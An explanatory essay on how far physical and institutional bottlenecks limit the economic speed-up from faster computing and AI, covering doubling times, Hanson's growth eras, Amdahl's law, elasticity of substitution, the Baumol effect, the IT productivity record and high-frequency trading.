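# How far physical and institutional bottlenecks limit the economic speed-up from faster computation

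## What would it mean for faster computing to shorten economic timescales?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces, stated as a yearly percentage after adjusting for inflation. In the richest countries it has been slow and surprisingly steady. Roodman reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that output per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Computers are many millions of times faster and cheaper than they were in the 1950s, and they have begun to do work that until recently only people could do, but the economy has not sped up in anything like the same proportion. Whether it could speed up if computing kept improving, or if machines came to do most human thinking quickly and cheaply, depends a good deal on what "faster" means.

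### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds. This year's increase becomes part of the base for next year's, so a small difference in the yearly percentage turns into a huge difference over a lifetime. The doubling time, which is the time an economy needs to double its output, makes this easier to see:

doubling time = 0.693 / continuous growth rate

Here 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The continuous growth rate is a little lower than the yearly percentage because it accounts for compounding within the year. The difference hardly matters at 2% a year, where the continuous rate is 1.98% and output doubles in 35 years. At 30% a year, the continuous rate is 26.2% and output doubles in 2.6 years, whereas dividing 0.693 by 0.30 would incorrectly give 2.3 years.

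| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 900 years | 101 |
| 2% | 35 years | 122 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 159 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |
| 100% | 1 year | 102,400 |

An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year, which is hard to make sense of. When the economist Arnold Kling blogged about the idea, a reader asked how the world's population could start spending twice as much money within a month. Kling (2008) answered that the claim is about real production doubling each month, and that the growth of the past fifty years would have looked just as ridiculous in 1500. Most of the recent argument is about slower growth than this. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, which has become the usual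 threshold.

World output grows faster than American output per person, because population rises and poorer countries can catch up by adopting what richer ones already use. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, by Roodman's figures, whereas American output per person takes about four decades to double.

Steady doubling is also an assumption, though a very common one. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence that total factor productivity (roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If so, each doubling of productivity takes twice as long as the one before, and keeping the doubling time constant would already require some acceleration.

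### What "faster" can refer to

Suppose an engineer's simulation used to run overnight and now takes a minute. The engineer can look at the result and try something else before lunch. If the firm instead buys a hundred more computers of the old kind, it can run a hundred more simulations every night and so complete more per year, but the engineer still waits until morning for each result.

A population of machine minds might be faster than ours or only more numerous, and the two need not have the same effect on growth. The difference is large for work done in a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, pointed out in the 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* that hiring ten thousand researchers for one year will not yield what a team of a hundred would achieve over a century.

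In communication, bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second, and latency is the delay before a signal arrives. A new cable across an ocean may carry a thousand times as much video as the old one without delivering the first frame any sooner, because the signal has to travel the same distance.

Finally, the whole economy may grow faster, so that its doubling time falls. Gains in computing speed, volume or bandwidth do not guarantee this. An accountant whose software completes a tax return in one second still has to wait for the client to find the receipts. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process cannot speed up the whole beyond the limit set by the remaining parts.

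### Level effects and growth effects

If faster computing makes the economy richer, it can do so through a one-off rise in income, called a level effect, or through faster growth, called a growth effect. *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the difference with a parable about a friend who earns $100,000 a year, spends all of it, and is persuaded to invest. The friend buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Income rises to $100,500 and stays there, which is a level effect. If the friend instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the holding would grow by 4% a year and double about every 18 years for as long as the reinvestment continued. This is a growth effect because each gain helps to produce the next.

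Yudkowsky's example from computing is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, run on its own code. The first run makes the compiler faster, but running it again brings no further speed-up, so the gain does not compound.

In an economy growing at 2% a year, a technology that raised output by 10% once would put the country about five years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but the doubling time would still be 35 years. Ordinary growth is largely a series of such one-time gains, and steady improvements in computers may be part of what sustains the 2% rate. To shorten the doubling time, the gains have to be consistently more frequent or larger relative to the economy.

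### Hanson's sequence of eras

Much of the discussion about whether the economy's doubling time could fall to months goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, sets out the case for general readers. A "singularity" here is an abrupt break with earlier trends, after which growth is much faster.

Hanson reads economic history as a series of eras, each with a roughly constant doubling time. Our hunter-gatherer ancestors increased from about 10,000 to about 4 million over some 2 million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. With industry, the doubling time of world output fell to about 15 years, 60 times as fast as in the farming era. Each transition took less time than a single doubling in the previous era. If another transition multiplied the growth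 rate by a similar factor, world output would double in "a week to a month".

Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. The shorter range seems to come instead from Hanson's 1998 technical paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fitted two curves to about two million years of estimated world output. Hanson's preferred curve treats the shift to industry as still incomplete, with an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years that the world has yet to reach. Applying past jumps to that figure gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The other curve adds four exponential terms and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The longest doubling times from the two curves therefore differ roughly ninetyfold. When Hanson refitted both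 curves using only data up to 1900, the four-term curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century and the preferred curve predicted 22-fold, compared with actual growth of 37-fold.

A more basic problem is that there have been only two transitions, or three if the earlier growth of animal brains counts as an era. Two cases cannot show how widely such jumps vary. The pattern also does not explain what causes them. Hanson concedes that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose, which makes it hard to judge whether the same cause is still at work. Hanson does propose a trigger for the next jump, machines that replace human labour, but the argument for it comes from a separate growth model, not the historical series. Hanson is suitably cautious in the abstract of a later version of the paper, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a new era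 with a doubling time of days.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* calls most premodern growth data extremely unreliable, and traces one widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It finds the evidence at least as consistent with a one-off modern transition as with a long history of acceleration.

The same record can also support a smooth curve instead of Hanson's steps. *Hyperbolic growth* lists a first doubling after the year 0 that takes 1,000 years, followed by doublings of 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. After 1975 the doubling times lengthen again, to 20 years and more. Roodman fits a model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. On a suitably scaled graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a line. Projected forward, that line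 reaches infinite output, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman does not take this literally, but sees it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. An earlier projection gives reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year.

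Growth rates have changed enormously before, so the possibility of another large change should not be dismissed out of hand. But the historical series is not enough to determine how large the next change might be, or whether computers could cause it.

### The 2008 debate over very fast minds

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long exchange of blog posts, which includes Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008), and the researcher Carl Shulman joined in the comments. Yudkowsky objected that the sequence of eras extended a pattern without explaining what had caused the earlier jumps, or whether those causes still operate. Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes, such as the human thought that has driven the steady improvement of computer chips. The whole record of that improvement comes from brains running at one speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster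 replaced them, Yudkowsky argued, technological progress ought to speed up, whatever the old trend lines show. But Yudkowsky thought one could say only that things should go faster, not that the doubling time should fall by half. When asked how surprising it would be if the sequence failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson expected software copies of human brains to move the economy to a faster steady growth rate, with easy improvements coming before hard ones, as in earlier eras. Shulman thought Hanson greatly underestimated the change. He argued that workers who could fit a hundred years of study into eight hours would soon design better minds than their own, and that fully automated factories might double in well under a week.

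Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the cleanest version of the argument. Suppose that chip engineers run as software on the chips they design, and that computing speed doubles after every 18 months of their own working time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, then four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. Yudkowsky says physical limits would stop the doublings at some point, and the post does not claim to be realistic. It also assumes that the engineers work through robots whose sensors and manipulators speed up along with the engineers' thinking. If they lag behind, Yudkowsky notes, their progress determines how quickly chips improve. Hanson objected that the model leaves out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth theory.

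The disagreement continues, though it now concerns AI systems more than copied brains. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. It lists physical bottlenecks and regulation among the open questions. Clancy and Besiroglu debated the point the same year in *The Great Inflection?*, and their positions represent the two camps well.

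Tamay Besiroglu gives a 65% chance that economic growth will reach at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more once AI does the vast majority of human tasks. Investment can multiply machine workers far faster than people can raise children. More workers produce more ideas and output, which pay for more machine workers.

Matt Clancy expects some increase in growth but puts the chance of explosive growth at only 10% to 20%. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, but American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. As long as some necessary tasks still depend on people, they will hold back the rest.

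## How much does the whole speed up when only the computing part does?

Clancy objects that the tasks which still depend on people will hold back the rest. The arithmetic behind this objection is simple, and easiest to see in a single project.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 days. The team spends 90 of them waiting for computers and the other 10 on meetings, measurements and decisions, with no overlap. Computers a hundred times faster would cut the 90 days to 0.9. The project would then take 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast. Infinitely fast computers would save only the remaining 0.9 days, so the project would still take 10 days, a tenfold speed-up.

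More generally, let p be the share of the original time spent computing, and k the factor by which computing speeds up. If the old job took one unit of time, the new one takes (1 − p) for the unchanged part and p/k for the faster part. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows without limit, p/k approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). Most of the gain comes early. With p = 0.9, computers ten times faster give a speed-up of 5.3, more than half of the maximum of 10. Moving half of the remaining human work onto the computers would raise p to 0.95 and double the maximum to 20, whereas increasing k cannot raise the maximum.

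Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, first made this argument in a short conference paper that contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) was answering engineers who wanted to build faster machines by joining many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and these seemed to have to run one after another. Amdahl thought that careful design might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Extra processors could therefore speed up the whole by a factor of five to seven at most. Processors also interfere with one another. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory needed 2.2 times the hardware of one and delivered 1.8 times the performance. The formula leaves out this interference, so in that respect it overestimates the speed-up.

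Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs that spent between 0.4% and 0.8% of their time on serial work. With those percentages, Amdahl's formula gives only about 110 to 200. The figures differ because engineers who get a bigger machine rarely run the old problem on it. They simulate the same beam on a finer grid, so the parallel work grows while the time for loading and starting the program stays the same. Gustafson compared the machine with a single processor working through the enlarged problem. On that single processor, the serial work would take only four to eight millionths of the total time, and with this fraction Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of about a thousand. Whether the gain is worth a factor of a thousand depends on how much people value the finer grid.

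The same two readings apply to people who work with AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats AI agents as the processors and routine subtasks as the parallel work. The part of a job that needs human thought because it is new corresponds to 1 − p. Adding agents cannot make a job take less time than this part does, but it lets a person take on more routine jobs at once. The paper's simulations show what follows from these assumptions and are not evidence for them.

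Amdahl's law applies only to steps that follow one another. When steps run side by side, the slowest determines when the work finishes. If an architect needs four weeks to draw up a house and a surveyor needs six weeks to test the soil, and both start on the same day, instant drawings would not let building start any sooner. A firm that builds many houses can have fifty surveys under way at once, so its yearly output depends more on what surveyors cost, and whether anything else can do their job, than on how long each survey takes.

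### Substitution between computing and everything else

Unlike the 100-day project, an economy can change its mix of inputs. When computing gets cheaper, carmakers run more crash tests in simulation and fewer with real cars. Economists measure how easily such swaps happen by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%.

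The standard way to build σ into a model is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [a·C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is the economy's output, C is the quantity of computing, and X is the quantity of all other inputs, including labour, buildings, energy and land. The weight of computing, a, is between 0 and 1. "Constant" means that σ stays the same however much of each input the economy uses, which is a strong assumption.

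At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, just as a second lorry carries nothing without a second driver. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra computing always raises output, but by less and less, and output approaches a ceiling that depends on X. The scarce input is then a bottleneck, or "weak link". Economists often illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, a fault that good engines could not make up for.

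At σ = 1 the function becomes Y = C^a × X^(1−a), and the ceiling disappears. But if a is 0.02, a million times as much computing still raises output by only 32% when X is fixed. When σ is above 1, for example 2, output grows roughly in proportion to C once C is large enough, even if X never grows.

### Infinite software

How high is the ceiling when σ is below 1? The weight a is not something anyone can look up, but income shares are. In competitive markets each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Under the CES function, computing's share of total income is then

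s = a·(C/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

and everything else earns the remainder,

1 − s = (1−a)·(X/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Now let C become unlimited while X stays fixed. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the computing term in the production function shrinks to zero. That leaves new output equal to (1−a)^(σ/(σ−1))·X. Dividing this by the old output Y, and substituting the expression for 1 − s, gives

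new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The result depends only on s and σ, not on the unknown weight. At σ = 0.5 it equals 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's ceiling with s as a share of income instead of a share of time.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives this formula and applies it to software, which makes up about 2% of American output. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98. That would make the country about 2% richer, roughly the gain from one year of ordinary growth.

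Charles Jones, the first of the two economists, has turned this into a rule of thumb. In slides for a talk to Stanford alumni, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put it that infinite amounts of a task raise output by that task's share of output. This works only for small shares and σ near 0.5. At σ = 0.3 unlimited software adds 0.9%, and at σ = 0.8 it adds 8%. For something as small as software the difference hardly matters, since all of these are small gains. For larger shares it matters enormously:

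| Share of income of the unlimited input | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |

*Output after one input becomes unlimited, as a multiple of output before, with all other inputs fixed.*

With a 50% share, output doubles at σ = 0.5 and rises sixteenfold at σ = 0.8. The existence of bottlenecks therefore doesn't settle how much the whole speeds up, because the effect can range from barely noticeable to unrecognisable even when σ is below 1.

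The estimates of σ are too uncertain to narrow the range of possible gains much. Labour earns about two thirds of American output, and Jones and Tonetti assumed that half of this, or a third of output, pays for cognitive work. The January 2026 version of their paper used σ = 0.5, so unlimited cognitive work raised output by 50%. The March version lowered σ to 0.3, which reduces the gain to about 19% (the paper prints 18%). By July they were using 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, which would reduce the gain to 11%. An article by Jones in the summer also gave 19%, but for half of all inputs instead of a third, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That combination implies σ = 0.2.

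The evidence behind these choices is indirect. Nearly all of the many estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below 1. The recent ones that Jones and Tonetti cite are between 0.4 and 0.7, and the average in a survey of the older literature is 0.3. (The January version cited the same survey in support of about 0.5.) But σ in their model is the elasticity between tasks. Firms can replace labour with capital partly by giving machines tasks that people used to do, so Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates as upper limits on σ. That is reasonable, but the true value could be anywhere below those limits.

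All the gains in the table are level effects. If output rises by 50% over ten years on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year, its doubling time falls from 35 years to between 11 and 12, then returns to 35 afterwards. If the same gain takes twenty years, the doubling time over that period is about 17 years.

### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described the same phenomenon as it appears in prices. A Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times as much. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and if audiences keep going anyway, a growing share of spending goes to concerts. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which spending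 and costs shift toward activities whose productivity grows slowly.

The CES function produces this whenever σ is below 1. Suppose that computing and everything else each earn half of all income, that σ is 0.5, and that computing becomes a hundred times more plentiful. Buyers will take all of it only if its relative price falls by a factor of 10,000. Computing's share of spending then drops from half to about 1%, and output rises by 98%. A second hundredfold increase in computing raises output by only another 1%.

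Growth in output over a short period is roughly the sum of each input's growth, weighted by its share of income. An input that grows by 40% a year therefore contributes 20 percentage points if it earns half of all income, and 0.4 points if it earns 1%. A sector can keep improving rapidly and still lose its influence on the total, because its product becomes so cheap that its share of income falls. Computing's share of time shrinks in the same way in the 100-day project, from 90% of the schedule before the hundredfold speed-up to 8% afterwards.

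*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar shift inside AI research. As productivity rises quickly on automated tasks, the tasks only people can do become a growing share of the effective cost, until they determine how fast research progresses.

Jones and Tonetti point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly, as an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 would predict. But during the late 1990s, when computing was also getting cheaper, the share rose from 3.7% to about 4.3%. A fixed CES function with σ below 1 cannot produce that rise, so new uses for computers must have outweighed the falling price for a while, and they could do so again.

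### How far the calculation can be trusted

The infinite-software formula keeps everything else fixed. Once software is free and unlimited, the formula leaves the people and equipment that used to produce it idle, rather than moving them to other work. This omission is small for software, but for cognitive work it leaves a third of the economy's inputs idle.

If the inputs freed by faster computation moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the inputs already in place, X would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The total gain would then be (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). With a share of one third and σ = 0.3, output would rise by 78% instead of 19%. Jones and Tonetti use the same exponent elsewhere in their paper, where they let labour concentrate on the tasks that machines have not taken over. Not all tax lawyers could become good electricians, especially within a year, so the answer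 is presumably between the two figures. The lower figure gets most of the attention, although it is close to a worst case for a given σ.

The stock of machines and buildings may not stay fixed either. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer who builds AI systems, gives the example of hospital MRI scanners. They often cost more than a million dollars each, and the post attributes much of this to the skilled work of making complicated equipment in small numbers. If skilled work became almost free, scanners should become cheaper and hospitals could buy more of them. The post's cost breakdown came from a chatbot, so it is only an illustration, but the mechanism is sound. A calculation that holds the capital stock constant misses it, though how fast new capital could accumulate is a separate question.

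Extrapolation is a harder problem. Economists estimate elasticities from the modest changes in wages and machine prices that actually occur, but the formula assumes that σ stays the same as computing grows without limit. Economists cannot tell from today's data whether σ would turn out to be lower or higher. It might be lower because a carmaker that has simulated every crash it cares about gains nothing from further simulations. It might be higher because, at a low enough price, people find uses for computing that nobody would have considered before.

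Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives reasons to expect more substitution than the past record shows. Innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all tasks generically, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The Baumol effect strengthens this point, since it makes slow activities increasingly expensive and so raises the reward for speeding them up. People and machines may also perform bottleneck tasks together. If a nurse with a good diagnostic assistant can look after more patients, cheap computing has raised the productivity of an input that was supposed to be fixed. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than modelling them. A large reward also does not guarantee a solution, since the relative price of haircuts has been rising for a long time and barbers still cut one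 person's hair at a time.

Firms can also reorganise the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm can leave to people, do with AI's help, or hand over to AI in unbroken chains. For example, an insurance claim might go through ten steps, with a clerk checking the result after each. An AI that is reliable on only one step saves little, because the clerk still has to check its result and pass it on, but one that is reliable on eight consecutive steps also removes seven handovers. It may then make sense to give the AI a step in the middle that the clerk does better, because this keeps the chain unbroken. In the model, productivity therefore rises non-linearly as AI improves, and measuring how long each step takes today would underestimate the eventual saving. Reorganisation raises p in Amdahl's law.

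### What would make the bound fail

The ceiling exists only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs, stays below 1 and some input stays scarce. If σ were 1 or more, even when computing is extremely abundant, more computing could raise output without limit. This seems unlikely in an economy that needs food and houses, although a σ of 0.8 would already make the ceiling so high that few people would worry about it.

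The bound could more plausibly fail if machines take over more and more of the tasks in X. This raises s, but output is slow to respond. With σ = 0.3 and 95% of income going to unlimited inputs, output is only 3.6 times what it was. (It would be about 72 times if all labour and capital moved into the last 5%.) The bound disappears only when machines take over the last scarce task.

Bayesian Investor argues on these grounds that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects general-purpose robots to bring this about around 2030. But an elasticity would still matter, because robots need energy, materials and space, and these inputs would have their own share of income and their own elasticity. Bayesian Investor also expects limits on energy to remain.

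The bound also fails if computing makes the other inputs grow faster. Under the formula, once C is unlimited, output Y is proportional to X, the effective quantity of the scarce inputs, so the two grow at the same rate. If X keeps growing at 2% a year, output still doubles every 35 years. If abundant computing improved seeds, machine tools and building methods enough to raise X's growth to 4% a year, output would double about every 18 years, whatever the value of σ.

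## What did decades of faster computers do to economic growth?

The maximum gain from unlimited software depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which nobody knows well. The history of the computer is the nearest thing to an experiment on it, because for half a century computation has become cheaper very quickly while most other inputs improved slowly.

### A hundred million times more computing

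Desktop computers today have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the people who use them are not 100 million times more productive, as Jones notes in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (quoted in Conversable Economist). That increase in computing power amounts to between 26 and 27 doublings, or about one every two years. Over the same period, American income per person grew at about 2% a year and did not quite triple. Jones's graph shows that income has followed a 2% growth line since 1870.

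The growth record rules out the simplest optimistic view, in which computing can easily substitute for everything else (a high elasticity of substitution, σ). If computing earned 1% of income in the early 1970s and σ was 2, the CES function implies that a 100-million-fold increase in computing alone would have raised output about 10,000-fold. If σ was 1, output would have risen only 20% over fifty years, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary growth. We therefore can't use the growth record to distinguish a σ of 1 from a σ of 0.3.

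### The share of income that computers earn

Spending is a better guide to σ. When computing gets cheaper, its share of income falls if σ is below 1, because buyers do not buy enough more to offset the lower price, and rises if σ is above 1. This is why Jones and Tonetti emphasize the fall in computers' share since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

Something similar happened within information technology (IT). Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, give average figures for American business outside farming:

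| | 1974–1995 | 1996–2004 | 2005–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware, share of output | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Software, share of output | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Hardware, yearly change in relative price | −19% | −23% | −15% |
| Software, yearly change in relative price | −6% | −3% | −2% |

Hardware prices fell much faster than software prices, and software's share of output tripled while hardware's eventually shrank. This looks like a small-scale example of the Baumol effect. However, these shares overstate hardware's decline because they count only production in America, and much of the manufacturing moved abroad after 2000.

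The fall in computers' share of income from 4.3% to 3.0% is rather small given how much cheaper computing became, which suggests that σ is not far below 1. If the economy now has just ten times as much computing per unit of everything else as in 2000, which is far less than the progress in chips suggests, the share formula from the infinite-software calculation gives computers about 0.4% of income today with σ fixed at 0.5. It gives 0.02% with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti used in March. To get 3.0%, σ has to be about 0.86.

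Jones and Tonetti address this with a model in which computers keep taking over new tasks, which raises their share, while falling computer prices lower it. A low σ and a steady supply of new tasks could produce the same 3.0% as a σ close to 1 and no new tasks. The falling share is therefore decent evidence that σ is below 1, but poor evidence of how far below. The series also comes from a 2024 data release, which predates most of the spending on AI data centres.

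### The Solow paradox and the surge that followed

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. Growth in American output per hour of work had slowed sharply in the 1970s, just as computers were spreading through offices, and averaged only about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1995.

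Faster computers added little to growth partly because computers still earned only a tiny share of income. Growth accounting weights each input's growth by its share of income, so even a very fast-growing input adds little when its share is tiny. The gains also took years to appear. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's annual *Economic Report of the President*, traces many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s, and explains that firms first had to adopt the technology and then change how they worked.

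Computers clearly contributed to the growth in output per hour in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which was about 3% a year according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026). Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that computer prices fell by nearly 28% a year between 1995 and 1998. Firms bought so many computers that hardware's contribution to growth rose more than fivefold, to 0.46 percentage points a year, and software and communications equipment added another 0.30. The US Department of Commerce's *Digital Economy 2003* (2003) covers the industries that make IT rather than the firms that use it. Those industries contributed between 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points of growth in each year from 1997 to 2000, when the whole economy was growing by 4% to 5% a year, but only 0.1 points in 2001.

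By about 2004 the surge was over. Byrne and his co-authors put the combined contribution of making and using IT at 0.64 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2012, well below its level during the surge and slightly below that of 1974 to 1995. They noted that productivity growth began to slow before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot be the whole explanation. They still expected further gains from IT, partly because official price indexes seemed to understate how fast chips were improving. They forecast that output per hour would grow 1.8% a year in their baseline case, and about 2.5% if IT improved somewhat faster and spurred innovation elsewhere. Growth has averaged 1.6% since 2007, compared with 2.3% between 1947 and 2007, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington.

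During the surge, output per hour grew at 3% a year instead of 1.5%, which cut its doubling time from about 46 years to about 23. Nine years of this faster growth left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is a huge amount of money across the whole American economy, but it was a rise in the level of output per hour, not a lasting increase in its growth rate. It is the largest such rise that half a century of computing has visibly produced.

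### Markets that run in milliseconds

Timescales did shrink dramatically in one part of the economy, financial trading. Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of American shares, while traders in New York buy and sell a fund that holds the same shares. The two prices should move together. When one moves first, anyone fast enough can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one for an almost riskless profit, a practice called arbitrage.

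Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured how long these opportunities lasted in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, so this part of the market became about fourteen times as fast, but the profit from a typical opportunity barely changed. They estimated that this one pair of securities was worth about $75 million a year to whoever traded first. Firms spent heavily to be first. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities to cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

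The extra speed seems to have added little to output. Somebody deciding whether to build a refinery gains nothing from a share price that is correct 90 milliseconds sooner. The total profit available from being fastest stayed about the same, so the extra speed mostly determined who earned it. Computers have made trading cheaper for ordinary investors, but largely by replacing people on trading floors, which did not require the last few milliseconds of speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges hold an auction every tenth of a second instead of trading continuously. Exchanges would then run much more slowly than the computers connected to them, and traders would gain little from being another millisecond faster.

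*AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, a Gulf Times commentary, makes the point more generally. If a firm adopts a technology to get ahead and all its competitors do the same, customers may be no better off and GDP (gross domestic product, the standard measure of output) need not rise. Better AI for drafting lawsuits could work this way if the other side has it too. Trading is an extreme case because much of the work is reacting before somebody else does, and not all fast computing is a race of this kind. But it does show that a process can speed up enormously without speeding up anything outside it, such as the building of factories by the companies whose shares are traded.

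### Would growth have fallen without computers?

Another possible explanation for steady 2% growth is that electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept it from slowing, as Jones suggests in slides for a 2026 talk. AI might then be the latest great idea that lets 2% growth continue a while longer, a view Jones calls pessimistic but possible.

The growth accounts give some support for this. From 2004 to 2012, IT added 0.64 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, more than a third of the total, although the industry has never produced as much as 7% of business output. Without that contribution, growth would have been about 0.9% a year instead of a little over 1.5%, and output per hour would have taken around 75 years to double instead of around 45. This subtraction overstates the loss, because without computers the engineers and the money would have gone into something else,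 but it seems unlikely that the alternative would have improved anywhere near as fast.

If this reading is right, computers mattered a great deal, and people who cite the 2% line as proof that they didn't are mistaken. But it doesn't much help the case for an acceleration, because it means the economy needed one of the fastest technical improvements in history just to keep its growth rate roughly steady.

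### Machines that could only calculate

The more serious objection is that past computers are the wrong test, because they did arithmetic, storage and copying at enormous speed while people did the rest. As Jones puts it, a computer can invert a matrix at lightning speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In the terms of Amdahl's law, fifty years of better chips raised k, the speed of the computing part, but had much less effect on p, the share of the work that computers could do. A machine that thinks as generally as a person would raise p. In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Jones accepts that automating intelligence may have broader effects than semiconductors had.

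I find this objection mostly convincing, 

and Jones and Tonetti's own accounting supports it: they attribute most productivity growth since 1950 to machines taking on additional tasks, not to better machines on the old ones. The 100-million-fold figure measures improvement of the less useful kind.

But the range of automated tasks has also been widening for a long time. Jones and Tonetti mention lift operators, typists and travel agents, whose work has largely gone to machines, and growth did not accelerate. Radiology is a more recent reason for caution about forecasts of automation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Jones points out that radiologists are now more numerous and better paid than they were then, since reading scans is only one part of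 the job. To accelerate growth, AI would have to widen the range of automated tasks much faster than earlier machines did, and we cannot tell from the record of the computer age whether it will.

### What GDP leaves out

Growth may have sped up without the statistics showing it. Search engines, maps and video calls are free or cheap to use, so they add little to GDP. The Gulf Times commentary cites the economist Martin Feldstein, who observed in 2017 that the telecoms sector's share of GDP had hardly changed even though phones had become thousands of times more powerful than the biggest computers of the 1960s. He concluded that low growth estimates fail to reflect how much life had improved.

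Some of this can be fixed. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that adds the value of new and free goods to GDP. They estimate what Facebook or a smartphone camera is worth to people through experiments in which participants choose between the product and money and have an incentive to answer honestly.

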